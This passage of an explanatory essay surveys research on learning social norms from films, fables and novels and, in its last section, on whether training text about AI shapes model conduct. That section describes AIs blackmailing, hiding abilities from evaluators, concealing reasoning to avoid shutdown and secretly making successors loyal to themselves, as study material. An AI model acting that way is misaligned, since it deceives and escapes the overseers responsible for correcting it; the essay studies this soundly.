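The benefit of this training is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave the program's norms to a second, smaller model that answered questions about different cultures. Its answers reflected a relevant norm 52.4% of the time without these norms, 72.7% with norms the program wrote before training, and 76.8% with norms it wrote after training. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a larger model write down some norms first. Zhang and colleagues also tested the program on 1,000 Moral Stories from outside their own data, comparing the norm it wrote for each story with the one that had prompted the story.

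In all of these collections, someone knew the norm, or at least which conduct was good, before the program saw the story. *Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges that swapping its positive and negative labels would produce a classifier with the opposite values. The classifier would learn to prefer Goofus just as easily, because only the labels in its training on the strip indicated which boy to admire. To apply the same method to a society's ordinary fiction, someone would first have to label what each story endorses, which for *Madame Bovary* is the question Pinard and Sénard argued about in court.

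## Can a machine find what a story endorses without labels?

Ordinary films and novels don't label one character as the good example, as the *Goofus and Gallant* comics do with Gallant, so a program that learns norms from them has to infer approval from the text. *Social Norms in Cinema* (Rai, Zaveri and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this using only what characters say about shame and pride. The study collected these remarks from 5,435 Hollywood and Bollywood films and used a language model to infer the norm behind each one.

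### Shame and pride in the movies

The researchers used English subtitles from films released after 1990, about half from each industry. They searched for "shame", "pride" and related words such as "ashamed" and "proud", and kept the surrounding lines for context. One researcher then read all the results and removed stock phrases like "what a shame".

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, read each excerpt and answered three questions: who is ashamed or proud, whether that person is male or female, and why. The answer to "why" serves as the norm. The researchers gave GPT-4 two worked examples. In one, from a Hollywood film, a character calls a man a cheapskate for not paying back $100 and says "Shame on you". The sample answer to "why" is "not returning borrowed money".

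GPT-4 produced 10,445 reasons. In Bollywood, the reasons for shame included eavesdropping on a private conversation, expressing love for a man, and giving birth to a girl. In Hollywood, they included avoiding a confrontation, mistreating a woman, and not returning calls after sex.

An Indian volunteer checked GPT-4's explanations of why someone was ashamed or proud in 100 Bollywood excerpts, and an American volunteer did the same for 100 Hollywood excerpts. They judged 11% of the Bollywood explanations and 2% of the Hollywood ones to be wrong, and found a few more unclear. Those error rates are low, but the volunteers didn't check whether the films endorsed the attitudes behind the shame or pride, or whether people in India or America share them.

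The search found 5,409 excerpts about shame in Bollywood films and only 1,221 in Hollywood films. Hollywood characters tended to talk about their own shame, with sadness and in the past tense. Bollywood excerpts more often contained "you", conflict and the present tense, which suggests that one character was shaming another. Sexual conduct, gender roles and disrespect were relatively common reasons for shame in Bollywood, while poverty, incompetence and causing harm were relatively common in Hollywood. In both, characters shamed women mainly over sexuality and men mainly over incompetence.

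Some of this may come from the translation, since most Bollywood films are in Hindi and a subtitler chose the English word. Rai and colleagues also warn that films exaggerate, and they didn't separate comedies or science fiction from other genres. In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) similarly suspected that an earlier program, which wrote norms from conversations, produced some less correct norms because of scripted dialogue from films and television.

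### What shame adds, and when it misleads

Ilse's theft is compatible with any norm about stealing. If she had been ashamed of it, her shame would be evidence about the town's norms, because it would suggest that she expected other people to disapprove. Bicchieri calls this a normative expectation.

People do reason like this. In *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022) ran five main studies that varied the emotion a person expressed. When observers learned that someone was ashamed of a behaviour, they inferred that the person's group disapproved of it and adjusted their own conduct to fit. The studies don't show that this inference is always correct.

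The method fails, for example, when a villain expresses pride. If a gangster says he is proud of his son for killing a rival, the method would record killing a rival as a reason for pride. That may be true within the gang, but the film may include the line to horrify the audience.

Shame can mislead in the same way. In one of the Bollywood examples that Rai and colleagues wrote for GPT-4, a speaker refuses to beg other families to marry the family's daughters, and says that the girls won't live and the family won't be ashamed. Someone, apparently another character, answers that this would be a sin because God gave the girls life. The sample answer gives "not able to marry off their daughters" as the reason for the shame.

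This answer is accurate about the first speaker and probably about some real families. But the film seems more likely to side with the person trying to prevent a murder. The answer omits the norm against killing daughters because nobody in the scene used the word "shame" about it.

Shame also isn't always about conduct. Characters in Hollywood films are ashamed of being poor, but that doesn't mean there is a rule against poverty. And people can be ashamed without saying so. In 200 other excerpts, GPT-4 flagged 25 examples of unspoken shame, but two human annotators both agreed with it on only 5 of them. Rai and colleagues therefore used only scenes where someone says one of the words.

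*VideoNorms* (2025) uses clips from eight American and Chinese television shows. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, drafts a norm for each clip and notes whether the characters follow or break it. Three annotators who know the culture then correct the draft, so the method still depends on people who already know the norms. Because the notes cover broken norms too, clips of misbehaviour are useful, and the researchers chose *The Office* partly because characters in comedies break norms for laughs.

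### Heroes who do harm

A program would be less likely to misread the gangster's pride if it first worked out how the film presents him. Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) tested whether models can do this with folktales in *Probing Narrative Morals*. They asked whether the main character's acts involved things such as cheating or caring for others, and separately how the tale portrays the character, on a five-point scale from villain to hero. They kept these questions apart because a tale may celebrate someone who harms others, or treat a helpful character as a fool.

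Five students with training in literature rated 50 tales. On the villain-to-hero scale, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the students' average, where 1 would mean both ranked the characters identically. The students' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.70 with one another. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o, because the average of five ratings is steadier than any one of them, but the result is still impressive. GPT-4o did worse on questions about the acts themselves, with correlations of 0.66 for fairness and only 0.32 for respect for authority, on which the students also disagreed more.

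The result for heroes and villains comes closest of any in these studies to measuring stance separately from conduct. But many folktale heroes behave well, so a model could often predict the portrayal from the acts. A harder test would use only tales where a character's portrayal doesn't match their conduct, such as those about a thief the audience is supposed to admire. The scale also gives each character a single score, so it couldn't separate admiration for Ilse from approval of her theft.

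### Asking for the moral

A simpler approach is to give a model a story and ask for its moral. According to Mitran and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hobson and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for several kinds of narrative, and the results suggested that the model could approximate human interpretations. *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* extends the approach to plot summaries of more than 9,000 novels.

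It isn't obvious what would count as a correct answer, because readers can disagree about what a story endorses. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of Aesop's hardworking ant, who refuses to share his food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off and think the fable endorses the ant's refusal, while another may conclude that those who have plenty should share and think the fable condemns it.

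Wu and Piper therefore compared models with a range of readers instead of a single answer. They took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, machine-translated each into 14 languages, and asked three people to write a moral for each version. They also asked several models to answer as a native speaker from each country would. On average, a moral from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash was more similar to a person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

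But the two models gave much the same morals in every language. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's morals in 12 of the 14 languages. This sameness would be a serious problem for a program meant to compare societies, although the study found that people's morals also differed little between language groups and varied mostly between individuals. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when they wrote in different languages and 0.43 when they wrote in the same one, a difference small enough to be chance.

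The models also found more norms than people did. Two readers of a Korean novel's summary wrote "Fate takes strange paths" and "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o's morals for it praised self-sacrifice. GPT-4o then checked all the morals against a list of ten basic values. It found that 36% of the human morals expressed none of these values, compared with 3% of those from GPT-4o and Gemini. When Gemini did the checking, the figures were 5% and 0.1%. A model asked for a moral usually produces one, even where many readers saw only an observation about life.

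Using summaries makes it easier to identify what a story depicts but can make it impossible to tell what the story endorses. A summary of *Madame Bovary* would keep the events that Pinard and Sénard agreed about and lose most of the sentences they argued over.

### MORABLES

With a fable, at least, someone usually wrote the moral down. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, collected 709 fables and short stories, mostly Western, and tested whether models could choose each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf promises a reward to anyone who can remove a bone from his throat. A crane does it with her beak. When she asks for the reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, since she got her head out of his mouth unharmed. The options are:

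- There is nothing more valuable than liberty.
- Expect no reward for serving the wicked.
- Gratitude can turn pain into promise.
- Unity is mankind's greatest good, while ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing.
- Desperation can turn foes into allies.

The second is correct. To choose it, a reader has to reject the wolf's view of who is ungrateful, so the question does test stance to some extent.

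Marcuzzo and colleagues designed the wrong answers to catch different shortcuts. One is the moral of another fable with similar characters, and another is a different fable's moral with this fable's character traits added. GPT-4o wrote the other two, one from a list of the characters' traits and one from only the opening of the fable. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" looks like one written from the opening, because it fits the story until the wolf breaks his promise.

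Random guessing would score about 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.8%, GPT-4o 84.0% and the much smaller Mistral 7B 28.4%. Nearly every model's most common mistake was choosing the moral written from the story's opening.

The models had very likely seen many of these fables and their morals during pretraining, so Marcuzzo and colleagues altered the texts. They swapped characters for similar ones, so that a mountain giving birth to a mouse became a volcano giving birth to a rat. They inserted traits from other fables. They added empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact", and put a matching moral, such as "Accept things as they are", among the answer options.

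| Change to the fable | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Characters swapped | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Traits inserted | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Empty sentence at the start | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Empty sentence at the end | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Empty sentences at both ends | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| All of these | 71.7% | about 63% |

Swapping the characters made little difference, so the models weren't simply matching names to morals. They may still have remembered the plots, since a wolf with a bone in his throat is easy to recognise whichever bird helps him. The empty sentences hurt performance more. Mistaking a general remark at the end of a fable for its moral is partly understandable, because fables often end by stating their moral, but a careful reader would notice that the remark doesn't fit the events.

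Another version of the test replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 30.1% and Claude's to 17.3%. When Marcuzzo and colleagues asked about each moral separately, as a true-or-false question, GPT-4o accepted about 92% of the correct morals, but nearly half of the morals it accepted were wrong. The models also contradicted themselves. In 38% of the cases where Claude wrongly chose a moral over "none", and 21% of those where GPT-4o did, the model had called that moral false when asked about it separately.

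Choosing the best of five morals is therefore much easier than deciding whether a particular moral fits. A norm learner has to do the harder task, because it won't have a list that contains the right answer, and some stories don't have a moral.

Another problem with the test is that some of its correct answers are not the fables' original morals. People checked the fables, and the researchers replaced morals that reflected outdated values with updated ones that still suited the stories. This made the questions fairer, but it also removed some of the best evidence about whether a model can recover a norm that modern readers reject. A model could answer an updated question correctly just by choosing the most agreeable moral.

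Even a model that reliably identified the right moral might not act on it. The children in Rottman's experiment could say how beavers should divide their wood but didn't change how they shared their own stickers. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) investigates the related question of whether reading negative stories makes models' own moral decisions less accurate.

### Narrators who can't be trusted

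The wolf's opinion is easy to discount because he is a wolf in a fable. A narrator's opinion is harder to judge. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, collected 817 first-person texts, including blog posts, hotel reviews and passages of fiction. Annotators with degrees in English literature, or studying for them, looked for three signs that a narrator might be unintentionally misleading the reader. Six language models then tried to match their labels:

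| Sign | Example | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics | The narrator says it is hard to remember what happened | 64 |
| Another point of view that casts doubt on the narrator | A narrator about to accept a business offer overhears a judge calling the people behind it scammers | 36 |
| A stock type, such as a naive observer, a madman, a rogue or a clown | A schoolboy whose teacher takes away his paper airplane slyly starts another | 31 |

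The scores give rare labels the same weight as common ones, so a model can't do well by calling every narrator reliable. The annotators agreed fairly well before discussing their differences, so the definitions were usable. Most of the models were small, though, and none was among the strongest available in 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Even a higher score might not show that a model can detect unreliability in Booth's sense, which is a gap between the narrator's values and the work's. Even an honest witness may say "I think" or admit to a poor memory. Ilse's brother does neither, no one in his tale contradicts him, and he isn't a madman or a rogue. A program looking for these three signs of unreliability would probably call him reliable, although the boy in the snow suggests that the implied author doesn't fully share his admiration for Ilse.

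The annotators' labels, the ratings of folktales and the morals in 14 languages also record how readers responded to a text. Agreement with readers is useful evidence, since an author can usually expect readers to notice the intended stance. But if most readers miss an irony, a model that misses it too will score well.

*FocalLens* (2026) evaluated the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *The Yellow Wallpaper* and Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. All three identified the point-of-view character perfectly but had more trouble deciding whether a passage gives access to a character's mind or only describes what an observer could see. Two works are a very small sample, and the models may have relied partly on the extensive criticism of both in their training data.

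This skill would have helped in Flaubert's trial, where the lawyers disagreed about whose thought "the stains of marriage" was. But a model that correctly attributed the phrase to Emma would still have to decide whether the novel endorses it. *FocalLens* doesn't test that, and none of the other studies directly tests whether a model can tell an author's view from a narrator's or a character's. The evidence so far shows that capable models can usually suggest a moral that readers find acceptable and can often tell a hero from a villain, but it doesn't show whether they could tell what *Madame Bovary* endorses.

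## How should a norm learner weigh conflicting signs of approval?

A story can portray a thief as kind, make him feel guilty and send him to prison. A program that recognised all three signs would still have to decide whether together they indicate approval of the theft, and then what that reveals about the norms of the people who tell the story. Researchers have developed formal methods for a simpler problem, in which a newcomer works out a group's rules by watching it, but they have mostly tested these methods on simulations or explicit statements, not literature. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) reports that there is little research into how people infer norms, apart from a few simulation studies.

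### Learning from punishment

One approach starts from sanctions, which are acts such as scolding or fining that express disapproval. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes programs built by Savarimuthu and colleagues that look for the situations in which sanctions occur and infer the norms behind them. This approach assumes that the programs can recognise a sanction before they know any of the group's norms, which is reasonable because anyone can see that a shouting person is displeased.

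It can still be hard to tell what the sanction is for. Suppose a waiter shouts at a customer who ordered, ate, paid and left. An observer looking for a forbidden act would find nothing, because the customer's offence was failing to do something. The observer would have to compare this visit with visits that ended without shouting, and notice that the other customers left a tip.

The approach also needs plenty of violations, because a group that nearly always follows its norms rarely punishes anyone. And some punishments have nothing to do with norms. Cranefield and colleagues tried to deal with both problems by calculating the odds of each possible norm against the hypothesis that the group has no norms:

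new odds of a norm = old odds × (chance of the observation if the norm exists ÷ chance of the observation if there are no norms)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In their experiments, an act that broke a norm drew punishment about 98% of the time, and any other act drew it 1% of the time. One punishment therefore multiplied the odds that a norm forbade the act by about 98, and the absence of punishment divided them by about 50.

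Punishment in fiction is much less reliable. Suppose that in a collection of stories, misfortune befalls 20% of characters whatever they do, and storytellers separately punish 30% of those who break a norm. By the same formula, a character's misfortune would then multiply the odds that they broke a norm by only 2.2.

The method also learns from obedience. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by three equally good routes, and a possible norm forbids one of them. An obedient agent would take each of the other two routes half the time instead of a third. Each time the observer sees an agent take one of those two, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.5. Ten such choices would multiply the odds by more than 50, without anyone breaking the rule.

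Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents moving around a network of 35 points, under rules about which points to visit or avoid. When agents ignored the rules 30% of the time, about 67% of the plans the program produced after only 20 observations complied with the real norms, and it allowed about 85% of all compliant plans. The corresponding figures for Savarimuthu's approach were 5% and 1%, apparently because it ruled out too much acceptable conduct. The comparison favoured the new method because the simulated agents chose their routes the way it assumed and followed the types of norm it could represent.

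The program treated every punishment alike, whoever imposed it. Cranefield and colleagues suggested that a later version could discount agents who often punish trustworthy agents. A reader of *Madame Bovary* would similarly need to discount the disapproval of Homais, the ridiculous pharmacist.

### Learning without punishment

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) showed that a program can learn some norms without seeing any punishment. In its simulation, agents collect apples. An agent that walks past apples on someone else's land gives up an easy reward, and a norm against taking them would explain why.

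A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, of which five were real. It became confident of more real norms as it watched, reaching 83% of them by the end. But it picked up false norms faster, so the share of its confident norms that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

Some of the false norms were inferred because certain situations never arose. One agent cleaned the river regularly, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden. Novels leave out most ordinary events, such as using the toilet, so a program that learned from them could make the same mistake and conclude that people mustn't do these things.

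Other false norms overlapped with real ones. The newcomer judged each rule as if it were the only one, so it could come to believe several similar rules from the same behaviour when one was enough to explain it. A reader of crime stories has to avoid the same mistake. If a character who stole a loaf is hanged for murder, the reader can infer very little from the hanging about how the story judges the theft.

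The newcomer also missed a real norm. A farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do it. After 300 steps, the newcomer was on average only 40% confident that the duty existed. It often took the farmer's difficulty as a sign that there was no such duty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a rule that all the agents follow nearly all the time, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to approval. Their method would therefore work poorly on stories in which characters constantly do things that everyone condemns.

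### Missing evidence and contradictory evidence

If a learner puts the chance that people may eat on the bus at 50%, it may have heard nothing about the subject, or it may have heard a hundred people disagree. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by using two numbers. The lower one measures how much the evidence supports a claim, and the upper one measures how much room the evidence against it leaves. Complete ignorance gives an interval from 0 to 1, while strong but contradictory evidence gives a narrow interval somewhere in the middle. (A Bayesian learner can also keep track of this difference, but not with a single probability.)

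Olson and Forbus illustrate this with five pieces of advice. A bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say they shouldn't, a stranger says they should, and a sign says they can. The program assigns 90% of each statement's weight to its claim and leaves 10% uncommitted. After all five, the intervals for "optional" and "forbidden" both run from about 0.47 to 0.48, which shows that the program has plenty of evidence but that the evidence is split.

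Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that state a norm and 135 that don't. The second group included sentences from a synopsis of *The Tell-Tale Heart* and invented events such as "Karli yelled in the library". The program correctly found no norm in 131 of the 135. It avoids mistaking depiction for endorsement only because it learns nothing from depicted events. They named learning from stories as a next step and wanted to use reactions such as a mother shaking her head after her child yells in a shop.

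*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) also uses these intervals. Its method can give more weight to reliable sources, and it learns the norms of each setting separately. It counts a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing quiet there. That is sensible in a real library, but the same rule would count every thief in a story as endorsing theft.

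*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) uses explicit judgments from 360 people, who were shown pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether various actions were permitted, required or forbidden there. It reports that people accepted 97% of the actions that others had listed as permitted in the same scene, but only 66% of those that others had listed as permitted in different scenes. A norm learner that ignores the circumstances of an act will therefore often be wrong.

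### A sympathetic bread thief

These methods all infer norms directly from conduct, reactions or statements. A story adds another step, because the reader sees the society's norms only through the storyteller's attitude. The model below is an untested illustration with invented numbers.

It assumes that a society's norm, N, makes some stances more likely than others, and that a story's stance, S, makes some signs more likely than others. Given the signs in a story, C, the probability of each norm follows from Bayes' theorem:

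P(N given C) is proportional to P(N) × the sum over S of [P(S given N) × P(C given S)]

For each possible norm and each stance the story could take, the learner multiplies the chance that a society with that norm would produce a story with that stance by the chance that such a story would contain these signs. It then adds up the products for each norm, multiplies each sum by that norm's prior probability, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

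Suppose a learner reads about a man who steals a loaf of bread for his sister's hungry children, as Jean Valjean does in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. The learner starts out 90% sure that the storyteller's society forbids theft. Storytellers condemn a theft like this in 80% of their stories about it if their society forbids theft, and in 10% if it permits theft. For simplicity, we assume they approve of the theft in all the other stories.

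The signs in the story conflict:

- The reader shares the thief's thoughts, which is three times as likely if the story approves.
- A neighbour forgives him, which is four times as likely if the story approves.
- A court sends him to prison, which is four times as likely if the story condemns.

If the signs are independent, the learner can multiply these figures. The neighbour and the court cancel out, so the signs as a whole are three times as likely under approval as under condemnation. That gives four possibilities:

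| Theft is | The story | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Condemns it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 | 46.8% |
| Forbidden | Approves of it | 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 | 35.1% |
| Permitted | Condemns it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Permitted | Approves of it | 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27 | 17.5% |

The probability that the story approves of the theft, rather than condemning it, is now about 53%. But the probability that theft is forbidden has fallen only from 90% to about 82%, because societies that forbid theft also tell stories about thieves they can forgive. Even if the learner were certain that the story approved of the theft, the probability that theft is forbidden would still be 67%.

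### An exception for need

"Forbidden" can mean that theft is always wrong, or that it is wrong except in desperate need. Suppose the learner divides its original 90% into 80% for a rule without exceptions and 10% for a rule that excuses the hungry. A society with the strict rule condemns a hungry thief in 90% of its stories. A society that excuses need, or permits all theft, condemns him in 10%. (This keeps the average for the two forbidding societies at about 80%.)

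The bread thief alone can't show whether the society excuses theft out of need or permits theft in general, because either would lead to sympathy for him. But a story usually contains more evidence. Suppose another man in the same story empties the baker's till to buy drink, and the signs are three times as likely if the story condemns him as if it doesn't. A society that forbids theft, with or without an exception for need, would condemn such a man in 90% of its stories, while a permissive one would do so in 10%.

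| Norm | Before reading | After the bread thief | After both thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is always forbidden | 80% | 63% | 71% |
| Theft is forbidden except in need | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| Theft is permitted | 10% | 18% | 9% |

The exception for need is now more than twice as probable as general permission, because it explains both the sympathy for one thief and the disapproval of the other. The strict rule is still the most probable because it started out eight times as probable as the exception. After three independent stories like this one, the exception would be the most probable, at about 59%.

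The hungry children are also evidence that theft normally needs an excuse, since the storyteller would have less reason to provide one if it didn't. People may reason about the limits of norms in a similar way. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* investigates whether people who think a norm covers only certain groups have inferred this from the evidence or are simply biased against outsiders.

### How the calculation goes wrong

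The signs in a story are rarely independent. A writer who wants readers to like a thief will probably reveal his thoughts and also have a neighbour forgive him. Suppose the forgiveness adds no evidence once the reader has shared the thief's thoughts. The remaining signs then slightly favour condemnation, and the chance of approval drops from 53% to 22%. Counting the forgiveness as separate evidence was enough to reverse the conclusion.

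The probabilities also depend on genre. Films about bank robberies often present the robbers favorably, even in countries that punish robbery severely. If only 30% of such films condemned the crime in a society that forbids it, the same signs would lower the probability of the norm only from 90% to 88.5%. A learner that used the figures for realistic novels would greatly overestimate the film's weight as evidence against the norm.

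The learner also can't estimate these figures from unlabelled stories alone. A society that condemns theft and writes sincerely could produce the same books as one that admires theft and writes mostly satire. To tell the two societies apart, the learner needs some stories whose stance it already knows, from societies whose norms it already knows.

Treating copied stories as independent can cause an even larger error. With the original figures, each independent story about a sympathetic bread thief halves the odds that theft is forbidden. Four such stories would lower the probability to 36%, and ten would lower it below 1%. But if all ten are retellings of one old tale, they provide little more evidence than the first, and the probability should stay much closer to the 82% it reached after that story. Retellings still provide some evidence, since people tend to repeat stories they like and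 change the parts they don't.

### When to withhold judgment

A learner doesn't have to accept a norm as soon as it becomes the most probable one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested passive learning with a newcomer who obeyed a rule only if its probability passed a threshold. In other experiments, agents randomly picked a new set of rules to follow every ten steps, with each rule's chance of being picked proportional to how probable it seemed. This method encourages exploration, but the agents also abandoned duties halfway through, and groups eventually forgot those duties.

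The right threshold for refraining depends on how bad each mistake is. If stealing wrongly is ten times as bad as going without unnecessarily, a learner should refrain whenever the chance that theft is forbidden exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. At 82%, it should clearly refrain. The learner can still decline to say whether the society excuses hungry thieves, because it gives that exception a probability of only 21%.

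A norm learner should also withhold judgment when it has read few independent stories, or when a reasonable change in its assumptions would change the answer, as with the neighbour's forgiveness. If many independent stories disagree, reading more like them probably won't help. The learner should instead look for a circumstance, such as hunger, that distinguishes the thieves the stories excuse from those they condemn.

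When the stories don't vary that circumstance, the learner needs to ask people. "May a starving man take a loaf?" is a better question than "Is theft wrong?", because most people would answer the second the same way whether or not they excuse the hungry. The learner should ask several people, and also ask what they think their neighbours would say, because a social norm in Bicchieri's sense depends partly on what people expect others to approve of.

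## Do language models take on the conduct of the villains they read about?

The norm learners described so far are meant to learn what people approve of. A language model in pretraining only has to predict text, and it can do that well without learning to prefer good conduct to bad.

Suppose a model trains on 100 stories in which engineers prepare to switch off an intelligent machine. In 80 of them, the machine fights back, and the storyteller condemns it through the narrator's horror, the deaths of innocent people and the machine's destruction. In the other 20, the machine lets the engineers switch it off. When the model continues a new story that begins the same way, it should make the machine fight back about 80% of the time. It should do the same if all 80 storytellers had admired the machine. Their attitude affects what the model predicts after the machine fights back, such as the narrator's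 horror, but not whether it fights back.

A language model trained to predict the text of cautionary tales about rogue machines learns that machines in such tales go rogue. This is an accurate descriptive norm. Human readers learn it too, but it rarely affects their behavior because nobody asks them to play the machine's role.

### From prediction to conduct

Developers can turn a pretrained model into an assistant by beginning the text with a line such as "You are an AI assistant" and having the model write that character's part. The model is then predicting what an AI would do, and connected software can turn the prediction into a real action, such as sending an email the character has written.

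A simple formula shows how much depends on the character:

chance of an act = the sum, over all the characters the model might play, of (chance that it plays the character × chance that the character would do the act)

Suppose that, given an ordinary office task, a model plays a dutiful clerk 95% of the time and the cornered computer from a thriller 5% of the time. The clerk never blackmails anyone, and the computer does so 80% of the time, so the chance of blackmail is 4%. If the task sounds like the opening of a thriller, the model might play the computer 50% of the time, which would raise the chance of blackmail to 40%. This increase could happen without the model learning anything new about blackmail or ever approving of it.

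The formula suggests two ways to prevent the blackmail, though these numbers are invented and real models probably don't choose from a neat list of characters. Fine-tuning can make the clerk more likely, even in a thriller. New stories about machines can change what the model predicts a cornered computer will do.

### Training on good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects a model's conduct. They call the harmful version of this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which descriptions of badly behaved AI systems make later systems behave badly. They trained several language models from scratch, changing only the text related to AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading commercial models, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or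 pieces of words).

To measure misconduct, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

Other language models then wrote almost 15 million documents about AIs in situations like these, including research papers, news articles, lectures, film summaries and passages of science fiction. Half showed the AI choosing the good action and half the bad one. The documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question. The researchers kept the other 1,503 questions to check whether any effect would carry over.

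Four models show the main result. One trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two trained on ordinary text with one set of the new documents added, which made up about 1% of the total. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action:

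| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good conduct made a large difference, even on questions that had no matching documents. The table gives much weaker evidence that the documents about bad conduct had an effect. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% moved the model closer to guessing and doesn't show a clear preference for bad actions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the rise could be due to chance. There was no rise on the questions without matching documents.

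The timing of the documents mattered. In another version, the researchers added them only in a short final stage of training and used about a tenth as many. The model trained on documents about bad conduct at this stage chose the bad action 74% of the time on the first set of questions and 68% on the second. These rates are well above chance, so documents about misconduct can push a model towards choosing it.

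### What survives later training

Before releasing a model, companies fine-tune it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which could erase whatever it had picked up from stories. Tice and colleagues therefore gave all their models the same further training, on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested them again on the questions with matching documents, this time with the instruction "You are an AI assistant":

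| Documents added | Bad choices before further training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad conduct, final stage only | 74% | 48% |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good conduct, final stage only | 1% | 14% |

The differences shrank, but the models that had read about good conduct still did best. The strangest result is that the model in the second row, which had read about misconduct throughout its training, ended up behaving better than the one that had read no extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target, as other researchers have found with offensive text. They don't have a firm explanation, and with only one model per condition, the result may be due to chance.

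Reading about villains made these models worse when it came last in training, but apparently better when it came early and enough corrective training followed.

The questions are also limited, because they only ask a model to pick A or B, and picking the bad action isn't the same as carrying it out. Models this small couldn't manage a real deception over many steps. The added documents had little effect on standard personality tests, which measure things like how agreeable or conscientious a model's answers are. The models seem to have learned what an AI does in a particular kind of crisis, without taking on a villain's whole character.

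### Did the documents condemn the misconduct?

The writing model's instructions for the added documents about bad conduct were to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it would not do otherwise, with a focus on the AI's preferences. The instructions included no request for praise or blame. This matters because if every document had contained praise for the conduct, the results would show only that models learn from bad advice.

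The resulting documents take different stances on the deception they depict. In the random sample that Tice and colleagues print, a textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities from evaluators states that its aim is "not to endorse deception". A mock research paper describes an AI that passes dangerous code as safe, and recommends ways to prevent this. But a science fiction passage portrays an AI called Nysa as showing patience and good judgement when she hides her abilities. A film summary describes an AI that conceals part of its reasoning to avoid being shut down, and leaves the audience to decide whether the AI was right.

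The documents about bad conduct were therefore a mixture of condemning, neutral and sympathetic ones. Adding that mixture late in training still made misconduct much more common, so whatever disapproval it contained wasn't enough to prevent the effect. The study didn't compare condemning documents with sympathetic ones, however, and a set that consistently condemned the AI might have done less harm. (Experiments that put different warnings around the same content test this more directly.)

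The documents about good conduct often depict temptation. In one, an AI that has escaped human control considers conquest before deciding to examine its own goals instead. Tice and colleagues think this may be why adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. The added documents showed many AIs considering a bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered data rarely showed an AI facing a serious choice. If they are right, a story can safely show an AI considering misconduct as long as it decides against it.

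### Huckleberry Finn and his AI companion

Most of the added documents were short texts in which almost every sentence concerned an AI's decision, rather than stories in the usual sense. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. In a second set of 28,872 new stories, the virtuous character was an entity known only by an invented symbol.

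Both sets were much less effective than the short documents. The researchers suggest that fiction spends most of its words on other characters, scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply an example from a quiet scene to a crisis. The short documents also resembled the test questions much more closely. The second set did have some effect when the researchers told the model that it was the entity in the stories, which supports the idea that a model learns conduct for a particular character.

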